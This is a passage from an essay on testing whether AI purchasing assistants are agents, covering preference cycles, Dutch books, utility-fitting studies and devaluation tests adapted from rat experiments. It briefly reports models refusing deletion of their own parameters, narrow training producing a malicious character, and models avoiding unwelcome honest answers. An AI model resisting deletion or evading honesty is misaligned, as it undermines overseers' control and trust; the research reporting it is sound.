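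Goldstein adds that the initial agent is gone once another context replaces the first. The assistant that ordered the wrong seals on Monday would then not be the one answering the workshop's complaint on Tuesday. The capacity thesis doesn't rule out such a short-lived agent, but it is awkward to test. A tester who runs the same purchase fifty times in fresh sessions has tested fifty context agents once each, and the spread of results describes the model that produced them. To test one context agent repeatedly, the tester would have to copy a conversation partway through and continue each copy separately.

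Some philosophers doubt that even a single conversation contains a lasting subject. Jonathan Birch argues that successive steps of a model share only the transcript and the weights, which is too little for a mind to persist, and calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over. For each token it processes, a model stores vectors that record features of that token in its context, and later steps draw on these vectors directly. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier positions. These links could carry a lot of information beyond the text itself, but whether any of it amounts to a lasting goal is a separate question.

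Which part is being judged also matters when a service switches models halfway through a conversation, perhaps using a cheap model to search and a better one to order. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, identifies the conversational partner with a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, which can survive the switch. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch brings in a new individual. The thread is the more useful subject for a test of a whole purchase, because the tester wants to catch failures such as losing the part number during the switch.

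### Characters and the model that plays them

The idea that one model can host many agents appears earlier in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper describes a chatbot as playing a character that its prompt and the conversation so far suggest. More precisely, it says, the chatbot maintains a range of possible characters and narrows that range as the conversation continues.

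They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A person would settle on an object at the start. The chatbot instead gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and names an object only when the user gives up. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same answers, which shows that it had never settled on one even though its answers were consistent.

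A tester could use the same trick on the purchasing assistant by regenerating its replies. Before the assistant has written down a part number, it might pursue a different part in each reply. Once "only part 4471 fits" is in the context, it should pursue that part every time. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, which is roughly how the assistant uses its notes.

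They hold that the underlying simulator has no agency at all, and that a dialogue agent "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*". A character can only play at having full agency. They concede that the distinction starts to look "a little moot" when role-play has real effects, for instance through email. A human actor who plays a thief has ends of their own, such as giving a good performance, that can explain what they do on stage. If the simulator has no ends, only the ends of the character it plays, the careful buyer, could explain the order, so either that character is the agent or there is no agent.

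Their 2023 paper focuses on models before reinforcement learning. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the older picture understates how persistent characters are. Developers now train a model to present one helpful assistant, and researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code can also make it behave like a malicious character in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates, the character within one conversation and the character across all of a model's conversations. The second gives the tester more behaviour to examine, but it brings back the conflicts between separate sessions that the context agent avoided.

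Developers can partly choose what a system treats as itself, so asking the system what it is won't settle which part is being judged. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained versions of five models to regard themselves as, among other things, their weights, one running instance, or an agent with tools. The versions that saw themselves as agents with tools rejected deleting their parameters in 19–70% of responses. In four of the five models, they did so less often than the versions that saw themselves as weights.

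### How far memory helps

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that even a scaffold produces a stable subject. They set four conditions that anything must meet before we can call it an agent:

- *identifiability*: we can say what belongs to it and what belongs to its surroundings;
- *continuity*: it remains the same agent during a session;
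- *persistence*: it remains the same agent across sessions, and small disturbances don't dissolve it;
- *consistency*: its objectives, actions and descriptions don't contradict one another.

They argue that language models threaten all four. A model keeps no record between calls, gives different answers to the same question, is highly sensitive to small changes in wording and has access to the world only through text. A scaffold can add a memory, but they consider memory "just another form of context". The model may contradict what it retrieves, and two assistants may share one store of memories.

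By 2026, such systems commonly had stored memory. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an agent that begins a task with the provider's instructions, a set of memories and directions for its tools. Stored memory partly answers Perrier and Bennett, and their own description of memory helps to show why. If a model can be coherent within a conversation because it reads its earlier choices there, it can be coherent across conversations by reading them from a file. On Monday the assistant saves a note that part 4471 has replaced part 4470, and on Tuesday it reads the note and orders part 4471. The model with its scaffold has then done across two sessions what Goldstein accepts that a context agent can do in one.

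Memory doesn't remove the other problems. The scaffold may fetch the wrong note, and a model given the right one may still sample the wrong digit. But agents can have lapses, and these errors look like lapses unless they are so common that the notes make little difference. Perrier and Bennett call the size of the effect largely an empirical question.

Their point about identifiability is harder to answer, because anyone can copy a file. If the workshop loads Monday's notes into two assistants, both continue Monday's plan and each may order twelve seals. Each is coherent with Monday's assistant, but the workshop would then have twenty-four seals. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) proposes testing what carries a system's identity by altering its memory, moving it to new machinery and branching it into copies. A tester could adapt this to the assistant by deleting the note about part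 4471, or by giving the notes to a different model. If changing the notes changes the plan but changing the model does not, the tester has good reason to judge the scaffolded system and not the model alone.

### When every part passes

Many products divide a task among several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows why checking each model separately isn't enough. In the main example, a system has to forecast which sector will produce the largest American AI start-up flotation of 2026. It gives four specialist models one sector each: infrastructure, model labs, applications and everything else. Each specialist answers a single yes-or-no question with a reasonable-looking probability. Exactly one of the four answers must be yes, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.50. If the system bought a ticket on each sector, priced at that sector's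 probability in dollars and paying $1 if the sector won, it would spend $2.50 and get back $1 whatever happened.

Kotawala measures the fault as the distance from the system's forecast to the nearest coherent one. For *m* outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and as long as the correction pushes no probability below zero, the distance is

|Σ*p* − 1| / √*m*

Here that gives 1.50 / 2 = 0.75. Subtracting 0.375 from each probability makes the forecast coherent. A system with coherent parts is guaranteed to be coherent as a whole only if no constraint links the questions that different parts answer.

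Kotawala tested how often this happens by distributing related questions at random among four models in 1,876 trials. Each model's forecasts were coherent before the mixing, so any incoherence came from the combination. The combined forecasts were incoherent in 94% of cases where exactly one outcome had to occur, and in 33% of cases involving "A and B". When the exactly-one-outcome cases were rerun with stronger models, the rate was 97.8%, although the average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072. The distances are more informative than the rates, since even a tiny mismatch counts as incoherent. Most of these trials simulated the division of labour and none involved buying anything, so they don't show how often a deployed purchasing system would fail.

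The cause seems to be largely what information each part has. When Kotawala gave the specialists the full list of outcomes, one another's forecasts and the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, the average distance in a set of hard cases fell from 0.519 to 0.298. *Global Coherence* (2026) argues more generally that no amount of reasoning can recover a distinction that is missing from the available information. Suppose one of the workshop's models spends £540 on seals and another spends £80 on a courier, and each has been told only that the limit is £600. Each has stayed within the limit on its own, but the workshop has spent £620.

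A system of several models can also do better than its parts. In another of Kotawala's experiments, a planner built on a leading reasoning model could consult the specialists repeatedly before submitting a forecast, and none of its 200 forecasts was incoherent. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue more broadly that a system can have a kind of agency that its simpler components lack. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when those relations change. For example, one model might propose parts carelessly while another only checks part numbers against the catalogue. Together they could keep trying until they found a seal that fitted, which neither would manage alone. So neither a good nor a bad verdict on the parts carries over to the whole.

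### Committees and companies

Groups of people raise the same problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), count something as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. They argue that some groups qualify. The main obstacle is that a group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three of the workshop's staff agree to order seals if and only if the pump needs them and the budget covers them.

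| | The pump needs seals | The budget covers them | Place the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer | Yes | No | No |
| Bookkeeper | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each person's are consistent. List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting included, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments whatever the members think, if it treats members equally and settles every question by the same rule from their answers to that question alone. If the staff instead voted only on the two reasons and let the answer about the order follow, they would place an order that two of the three oppose. That judgment belongs to the group in the sense that nobody could infer it from the members' views about whether to order.

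Kotawala's repair is similar, since it makes the whole coherent by overriding what the specialists reported. The comparison suggests that a tester should check whether a system of several models has a procedure that detects conflicts between the parts and resolves them, as the planner did. If the parts merely happen to agree on the tester's questions, a pass is weaker evidence that they form one agent. The analogy is limited because a committee's members are agents whether or not the committee is one, while a system's component models may not be agents.

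The largest candidate is the whole workshop, including staff and software. Perrier and Bennett allow that companies have a stable identity because legal practice maintains it. On List and Pettit's account, the workshop might well be an agent that ordered the seals so that it could mend its pump. But this wouldn't show whether the assistant is an agent, since it could contribute to the order without being one.

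Arbel and colleagues prefer to draw the boundary around whatever shares a coherent set of goals, even if it includes many copies and models. They admit that such groups are hard to find when agents copy themselves, merge and vanish, so they propose creating the unit instead, as a company that AI systems run and people own. They predict that these systems would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because they would need the company's money and computing power to pursue those goals, and that badly organised companies would fail. A tester would still have to check whether any particular company had become coherent.

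## Testing whether choices are consistent

Once a tester has decided whose choices to judge, the simplest way to check whether those choices are consistent is to offer options two at a time and see whether the choices fit a single ranking. They don't if they form a cycle, as when the workshop's purchasing assistant picks supplier A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Transitivity rules out cycles by requiring that anyone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. Completeness requires a preference, or indifference, between any two options. By a representation theorem, preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive if and only if we can give each option a number, its utility, so that one option is preferred to another exactly when its number is higher. Complete and transitive preferences put the options in order, perhaps with ties, so we can number them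 from the bottom up. Conversely, numbers can't form a cycle. For example, 3 is greater than 2 and 2 is greater than 1, but 1 is not greater than 3.

These numbers show only the order, so 3, 2, 1 represents a ranking as well as 100, 2, 1 does. To measure how much better one option is than another, a tester needs choices between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on the four classic conditions for such choices. These are completeness, transitivity, continuity (for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good) and independence (mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't reverse the preference between them). An agent that meets all four chooses as if maximising expected utility.

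The economist Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* why the "if and only if" is useful to testers. If a set of choices passes, no further test of the same choices can show they are irrational by that standard. The tester also doesn't need to know which choices are right. The same approach works for shopping on a budget. If the assistant buys bundle X when it could have afforded Y, it has shown it likes X at least as much as Y. It is inconsistent if it later buys Y at prices where X would have cost less.

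### Money pumps and Dutch books

Cyclic preferences can be expensive. Suppose the assistant prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 to exchange any supply contract for one it prefers. It starts with C's contract and pays a trader £1 to exchange it for B's. It then pays £1 to exchange B's contract for A's, and another £1 to exchange A's for C's. The assistant now has the contract it started with and £3 less, and the trader can repeat the same exchanges.

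This money pump works only if the assistant treats every offer as a fresh one. A resolute chooser would refuse the third trade.

A Dutch book does the same thing with probabilities, using a set of bets that lose money whatever happens. Goldstein constructs one for a language model that is asked about two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model gives some weight to each of three hypotheses about how likely the events are.

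| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every row is coherent, since the last figure is the sum of the two before it. Suppose the model answers each question in a separate session and always gives the answer with the most weight. It puts A at 30% and B at 40%, following P1. But P2 and P3 both put "A or B" at 30%, and their combined weight is 0.6, so the model gives that answer too.

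Suppose A and B can't both happen, and a bookmaker offers a model bets that pay $100, priced at the model's own probabilities. The model buys a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sells a bet on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If A or B happens, it collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither happens, no bet pays out. The model loses $40 in every case. Andrews proposes to score models by the largest sure loss per dollar of stakes, which here is 40/300, or about 13 cents.

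A person with the same uncertainty could avoid the loss by taking a weighted average of the hypotheses. That gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the first two.

### A cycle built from consistent rankings

Goldstein's main argument applies the same idea to preferences. Suppose a model spreads its probability over four ways of ranking three actions.

| Ranking | Probability | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
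|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B > C > A | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C > A > B | 0.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C > B > A | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Total probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A model that always gives its most likely answer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. None of the four rankings contains a cycle, but combining them produces one, just as a committee can vote inconsistently even when each member is consistent. Goldstein concludes that picking the most likely continuation of a question about choices is a different task from picking the action with the highest expected value, and that no amount of additional training data or computing power will turn one into the other.

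Chatbots generally sample their answers, though, and that changes how often the cycle appears. Three independent choices, each with a probability of 0.6 of going the way the table predicts, form a cycle with probability

0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.216 + 0.064 = 0.28

The second term covers the opposite cycle, in which B is chosen over A, C over B, and A over C. A cycle rate of 28% looks less damning when compared with the rates other choosers would produce.

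| How the chooser decides | Chance that three choices form a cycle |
|---|---|
| Goldstein's model, likeliest answer every time | 100% |
| Goldstein's model, sampling | 28% |
| Tossing a coin | 25% |
| Fixed ranking, followed 60% of the time | 24% |
| Fixed ranking, followed 90% of the time | 9% |

A tester who only counted cycles would need a great many trials to distinguish a model with no overall ranking from a coin flip, or from a chooser with a weak but consistent ranking. Asking about each pair repeatedly and comparing the frequencies works better. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does this for seven moral principles. Its lenient standard requires a single ranking to match the model's choices on every pair at least half the time, and its strict standard raises this to 90%. The chooser who follows a fixed ranking 60% of the time meets the lenient standard, but Goldstein's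 model fails it because it picks C over A 60% of the time.

Using more options also makes the test harder to pass by luck. Choosing between each pair by coin toss gives a consistent ranking of three options 75% of the time. Seven options make 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible sets of answers fit a ranking, so this method would pass about once in 400 attempts.

### What the argument assumes

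Goldstein's argument requires the model's probabilities to be semantically coherent, that is, to follow the meanings of sentences. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is P true?" must equal the probability of "no" to "Is P not true?" Goldstein considers a model that breaks this rule to keep its choices consistent. It could first choose between A and B and between B and C, and then make its choice between A and C fit the first two. Goldstein objects that this would make the model worse at predicting human text. That is a good objection for a model trained only to predict text, but a developer who rewards an assistant for good purchases is training it to do more than that.

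The argument also works only if the probability is spread over several rankings in a pattern that produces a cycle. If one ranking has more than half the probability, a model that always gives its most likely answer follows that ranking. Even if no ranking has more than half, the model's choices may still be consistent. For example, if A > B > C has a probability of 0.4 and A > C > B and B > A > C have 0.3 each, then A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and A always beats C, so there is no cycle. Goldstein acknowledges that much depends on whether the rankings largely agree.

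A model trained to predict human writing can be expected to spread its probability over several answers, because human writing contains many opinions and a good predictor has to give some probability to each. Goldstein adds that training usually penalises extreme predictions. Training by reward should instead move more of the probability to one supplier if it reliably scores better than another. A model can also reason in writing before it answers. Once it has correctly written out the prices and delivery dates, the most likely next words may well name the better supplier, in which case the model's prediction is also the better choice. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the four classic conditions, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning.

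Goldstein sets such training aside because the trained system still picks words by probability. As long as it samples and a second ranking has any probability, its choices can occasionally form a cycle. That supports the claim in the paper's title that such models can never be *ideally* rational, but it leaves open how often they fail, and agency doesn't require perfect rationality. The argument also assumes separate sessions, since a model that can read its earlier answers can stay consistent with them.

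Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) report the closest experimental test of Goldstein's mechanism in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of fifty items and asked which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is bigger and which isotope has the longer half-life. In one cycle, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The inconsistencies remained when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single noisy one.

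Their statistical test also detects inconsistencies other than cycles. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the test requires it to pick A over C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 85% therefore counts against the model, even though the ranking A, B, C still fits its majority choices. The number of rankings needed to account for a model's choices varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed one for three of the tasks and about three for the jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for the sizes of cities, which have a correct order, so some of these "preferences" may be competing guesses about facts. Goldstein's mechanism therefore looks plausible for some models on some topics, but not inevitable.

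### A utility function for five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on the other side. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which of two states each would prefer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

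Since the answers varied, they fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome is itself uncertain, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), about 84%. Mazeika and colleagues fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and used them to predict the rest. A good prediction indicates that one set of utilities accounts for choices that played no part in fitting it.

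Larger models were more coherent. Their preferences were more definite, and their fitted utilities predicted the remaining choices better. The chance that three sampled choices formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. For comparison, someone who followed a fixed ranking 99% of the time would produce a cycle in about 1% of cases. Simple classifiers could also recover the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models, so the ranking is present inside the models as well as in their answers.

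A rate below 1% is hard to reconcile with the idea that cycles are routine. But the test is easier than it sounds, because the list includes outcomes as different in value as a kayak and an asteroid strike, which a model can rank without finely graded values. Goldstein's cycles should appear mainly among options of nearly equal value, such as three similar suppliers.

### Wording, order and degree

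Models' choices can depend on how a tester asks. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by changing the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels of their questions, and by placing questions after pages of software code. In the two OpenAI models they examined, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. A high correlation across many outcomes can still hide reversed preferences between outcomes with similar utilities.

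The researchers interpret the effect of option order as a way of expressing indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it picked the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it picked the car in both orders. Averaging over the two orders also made the utilities fit better. This gives their interpretation some support, but averaging would cancel out a habit of picking the first option equally well whether or not the habit expressed indifference. The habit also matters in practice, because an assistant that buys supplies for a workshop would still favor whichever supplier a website lists first, even if its choices would balance out when the list was reversed.

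Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. They argue that a model that prefers one outcome to another should normally still prefer the first when it has more of what makes it good. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They kept 100 ladders after checks and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed the comparison between a ladder and another outcome if its rate of choosing the ladder outcome never fell as that outcome improved.

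On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of these comparisons. When choosing between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the more attractive one about 97% of the time, but their choices against outside options were often inconsistent with that preference. Larger models did not always do better. With reasoning switched off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Switching reasoning on raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

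A score of 59.5% is far from random, since seven different numbers in random order would rise steadily only once in 5,040 tries. The test is also strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. But a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes, because its curve is flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but it also had notably flat curves, so part of its score may reflect insensitivity to the improvements.

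Ajayi and colleagues compared two versions of GLM-4.5, but the comparison can't show how much later training improved coherence, because they scored the versions differently. The version that had only learned to predict text passed 10.1%, and the finished model without reasoning passed 79.5%. They scored the text predictor from its exact probabilities, which reveal tiny dips, and the finished model from repeated answers, which can hide them. On a measure that tolerates small dips, the two did about equally well.

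A purchasing assistant's consistency can also be tested with prices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tells models what a customer wants and asks them different kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the answers are consistent, a single dollar value for each item should account for all of them, with an offer worth the item's value minus its price. The answers fail this test. A purchasing assistant with this inconsistency might recommend one hotel when the workshop asks for a comparison and another when it asks what each room is worth.

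### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most of this evidence concerns stated preferences, which are what a system reports when asked. Revealed preferences are what its choices show, and economists have long known that people's stated and revealed preferences differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. But a decision about an imaginary runaway trolley is still only an answer to a question.

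Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *AI Revealed Preferences* and try to address it by requiring models to carry out the task they choose. Twenty models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. They were more likely to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These choices have a real consequence, but it matters to the model only if the model cares which task it does, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

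Cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 for the choices between questions. Some models had a strong habit of picking the option in one position, which produces cycles by itself. When Wang and colleagues excluded those models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the choices between questions and to −0.25 for the professional tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in 13 models. They prefer the figures that include every model, arguing that choices driven by position are incoherent too. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent models are, but less so for testing whether their values become more orderly. Goldstein is one of the paper's authors, and its results fit the modest reading of the earlier argument, that cycles never quite disappear but can become uncommon.

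Preferences measured in one setting may also not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from standard one-off questions and again from their moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to the other player's payoff and to the environment in the questions than in the games. A purchasing assistant might similarly rate low-emission suppliers highly when asked, then give emissions little weight when negotiating.

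In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high, and sometimes low. Other models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

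The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since adding an instruction to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. What the sponsor would fund could also affect their work. When the cause was generically harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt named no cause.

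This result shows that a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes that makes no detectable difference to how well it works. It doesn't show that the models had no ends. A conscientious clerk might fill in an order form equally carefully whichever charity the firm supports, because the clerk's end is to get the order right. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Stated preferences thus seem to predict some later choices better than they predict effort.

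### Ranking suppliers and getting seals

People's choices can form cycles too, as Goldstein acknowledges, citing work that goes back to Kenneth May in 1954. Andrews describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its choices were almost perfectly consistent, more so than those of human subjects in comparable experiments. The test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so it was fairly easy to pass. Even so, a criterion that ranked GPT-3.5 above humans as an agent would need some other defence.

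Even sensible ways of pursuing an end can produce cycles. Suppose a human buyer of parts compares suppliers two at a time on price, speed and reliability, and always picks the one that is better on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the suppliers rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on speed, and C, A, B on reliability. The buyer will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. A trader could exploit this flaw in the method, but the buyer is plainly trying to get good parts and has a reason for each choice.

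Goldstein argues that we can explain a human lapse as a bias or noise that disturbs an underlying attempt to satisfy desires, whereas the probabilities of words explain everything a model outputs, including its lapses. But explanations at different levels can both be true. Nerve cells explain how the buyer's hand moved, and we still say that the buyer signed the order to get the parts. So the question is whether ends and beliefs also explain the model's choices, and a few cycles among similar suppliers aren't enough to answer it.

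Consistent choices don't settle whether a system is instrumentally rational either. A ten-line script that sorts suppliers by price will never produce a cycle, however the options are worded, so nobody could run a money pump on it. But it would order the cheapest seals even if they didn't fit the pump they were meant for. P(*T* | not-*R*) is high for this test because many processes that don't fit means to ends still produce a ranking.

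Means-end coherence connects an outcome to the steps the system believes it requires, whereas a ranking only compares outcomes. The assistant could rank "the right seals arrive" above "the wrong seals arrive" in every session and every wording, and still order without looking up the part number. To find out whether the ranking guides what the assistant does, the tester would have to change the part number in the catalogue and see whether the order changes too.

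## Testing whether actions depend on ends and means

Psychologists have long run tests of this kind on animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or the rewards may have built a habit, so that the sight of the lever alone triggers a press. As long as the rat is hungry and the lever works, the rat would press in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change either the value of the food or what the lever does.

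### Spoiling the food and cutting the link

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed the value of the food. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received a second food without having to press. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever, by making the rats ill after they ate it, and gave a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, the first group pressed less than the control group. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or in strict alternation within a session.

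The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't learn by trying it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had learned later about the food. The control rats also had an aversion, and follow-up tests found it was about equally strong, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference.

The companion test leaves the food alone and changes what the lever does. In the typical version, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, the experimenter starts giving the rat the same food whether or not it presses. The rat presses less, although it still wants the food. The usual measure of how much an action matters is

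ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If a press brings food half the time and food never comes without a press, ΔP is 0.5. If food comes half the time whether or not the lever is pressed, ΔP is 0 and pressing does not make food more likely.

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned the two tests into criteria for when to explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and desires. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises the belief criterion as requiring evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion as requiring evidence that it wants the outcome. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, many researchers now call an action goal-directed only if it meets both criteria. The capacity thesis requires something close to this somewhere in an agent's activity.

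The same rat can meet the desire criterion early in training and fail it later. Adams found that after long training, spoiling the food made less difference to how much rats pressed, although *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that later experiments have not always reproduced this. Habits can also look intelligent. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers went with which signal. They kept choosing the correct lever but pressed just as much when the experimenters had spoiled the food, so their pressing no longer depended on the end.

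A rat can also fail the test while pursuing an end. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) describe rats that learn to work for sugar solution while hungry. If the rats are then made thirsty instead, they change how hard they work for the solution only if they have drunk it while thirsty before. Without that experience, they seem not to know what the solution is worth to them now. *Two kinds of purposive action* describes a later experiment by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which rats with an aversion to sugar solution pressed a lever for it as vigorously as ever, and stopped only after they encountered the solution again. One explanation is that they still wanted the sugar until they discovered that they now disliked it.

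Experiments on people have also had trouble producing habits through training. One early study reported that long training made people's responses habitual, but several attempts to replicate it failed, and *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that the apparent habits came from a weak procedure for making the reward unattractive. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three experiments in which pressing a key began to make the reward less likely. People adjusted just as well after three days of training as after less. So practice doesn't reliably turn purposeful action into habit, and a tester can't assume that it does in language models.

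### Four versions of one purchase

To adapt these tests to the workshop's purchasing assistant, suppose it has a tool called the part finder, which takes a pump's serial number and returns the number of the seal that fits. The tester invents the pump, so that the assistant can't know the part number from its training and has no other way to get it. The tester then varies two facts in the assistant's context:

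- *Whether the end is wanted.* The workshop either needs seals for the pump or has scrapped the pump and needs only a roll of gasket sheet.
- *Whether the means works.* A notice lists the makes of pump that the finder covers, and this make is either on the list or not.

The tester should not phrase either fact as an instruction to use or avoid the finder, because then the assistant could pass by obeying. The tester counts only whether the assistant decides to call the finder, before any result comes back, since the assistant would learn from an error message that the tool was useless. This corresponds to withholding food during the rats' test. In a further control version, a different pump is scrapped, to check that the assistant isn't just reacting to the word "scrapped".

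Suppose the tester runs each version 100 times in fresh sessions, and the assistant calls the finder at these rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Finder covers the pump | Finder doesn't cover the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Seals wanted | 90% | 20% |
| Seals not wanted | 15% | 10% |

When the workshop wants seals, a working finder raises the rate by 70 points. When it doesn't, a working finder raises the rate by only 5. The difference between these differences is the interaction:

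(90 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 65 points

Whether a tool works should affect the actions of an assistant that fits means to ends mainly when the assistant has a use for the result, so the tester hopes to see a large interaction. Chance could move the measured interaction by about 13 percentage points either way with 100 runs of each version, and by about 42 with 10 runs. The other three rates needn't be zero, because the assistant might sensibly try the finder in case the notice is out of date, and agents sometimes make mistakes.

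Other patterns, also invented, would point to different faults.

| Both hold | Only the end is wanted | Only the means works | Neither | Interaction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | Any mention of a pump sets off the call |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 | The call depends on the end but not on whether the finder works |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0 | The assistant uses any tool that works, needed or not |
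| 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 0 | Each fact has an effect, but the assistant doesn't combine them |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | The assistant can't use the finder, or has another way to get the number |

Psychiatric researchers draw similar distinctions. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* separates failures to learn what an action causes, failures to value the outcome, and failures to integrate the two. In the second row of the table, the assistant may have misread the notice, in which case it is acting coherently on a false belief, or it may have understood the notice and called the finder anyway. The tester can check by asking, in a copy of the same session, whether the finder covers this pump. A correct answer can't replace the test, because behaviour doesn't always follow knowledge, as *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior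 in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports of one group of patients.

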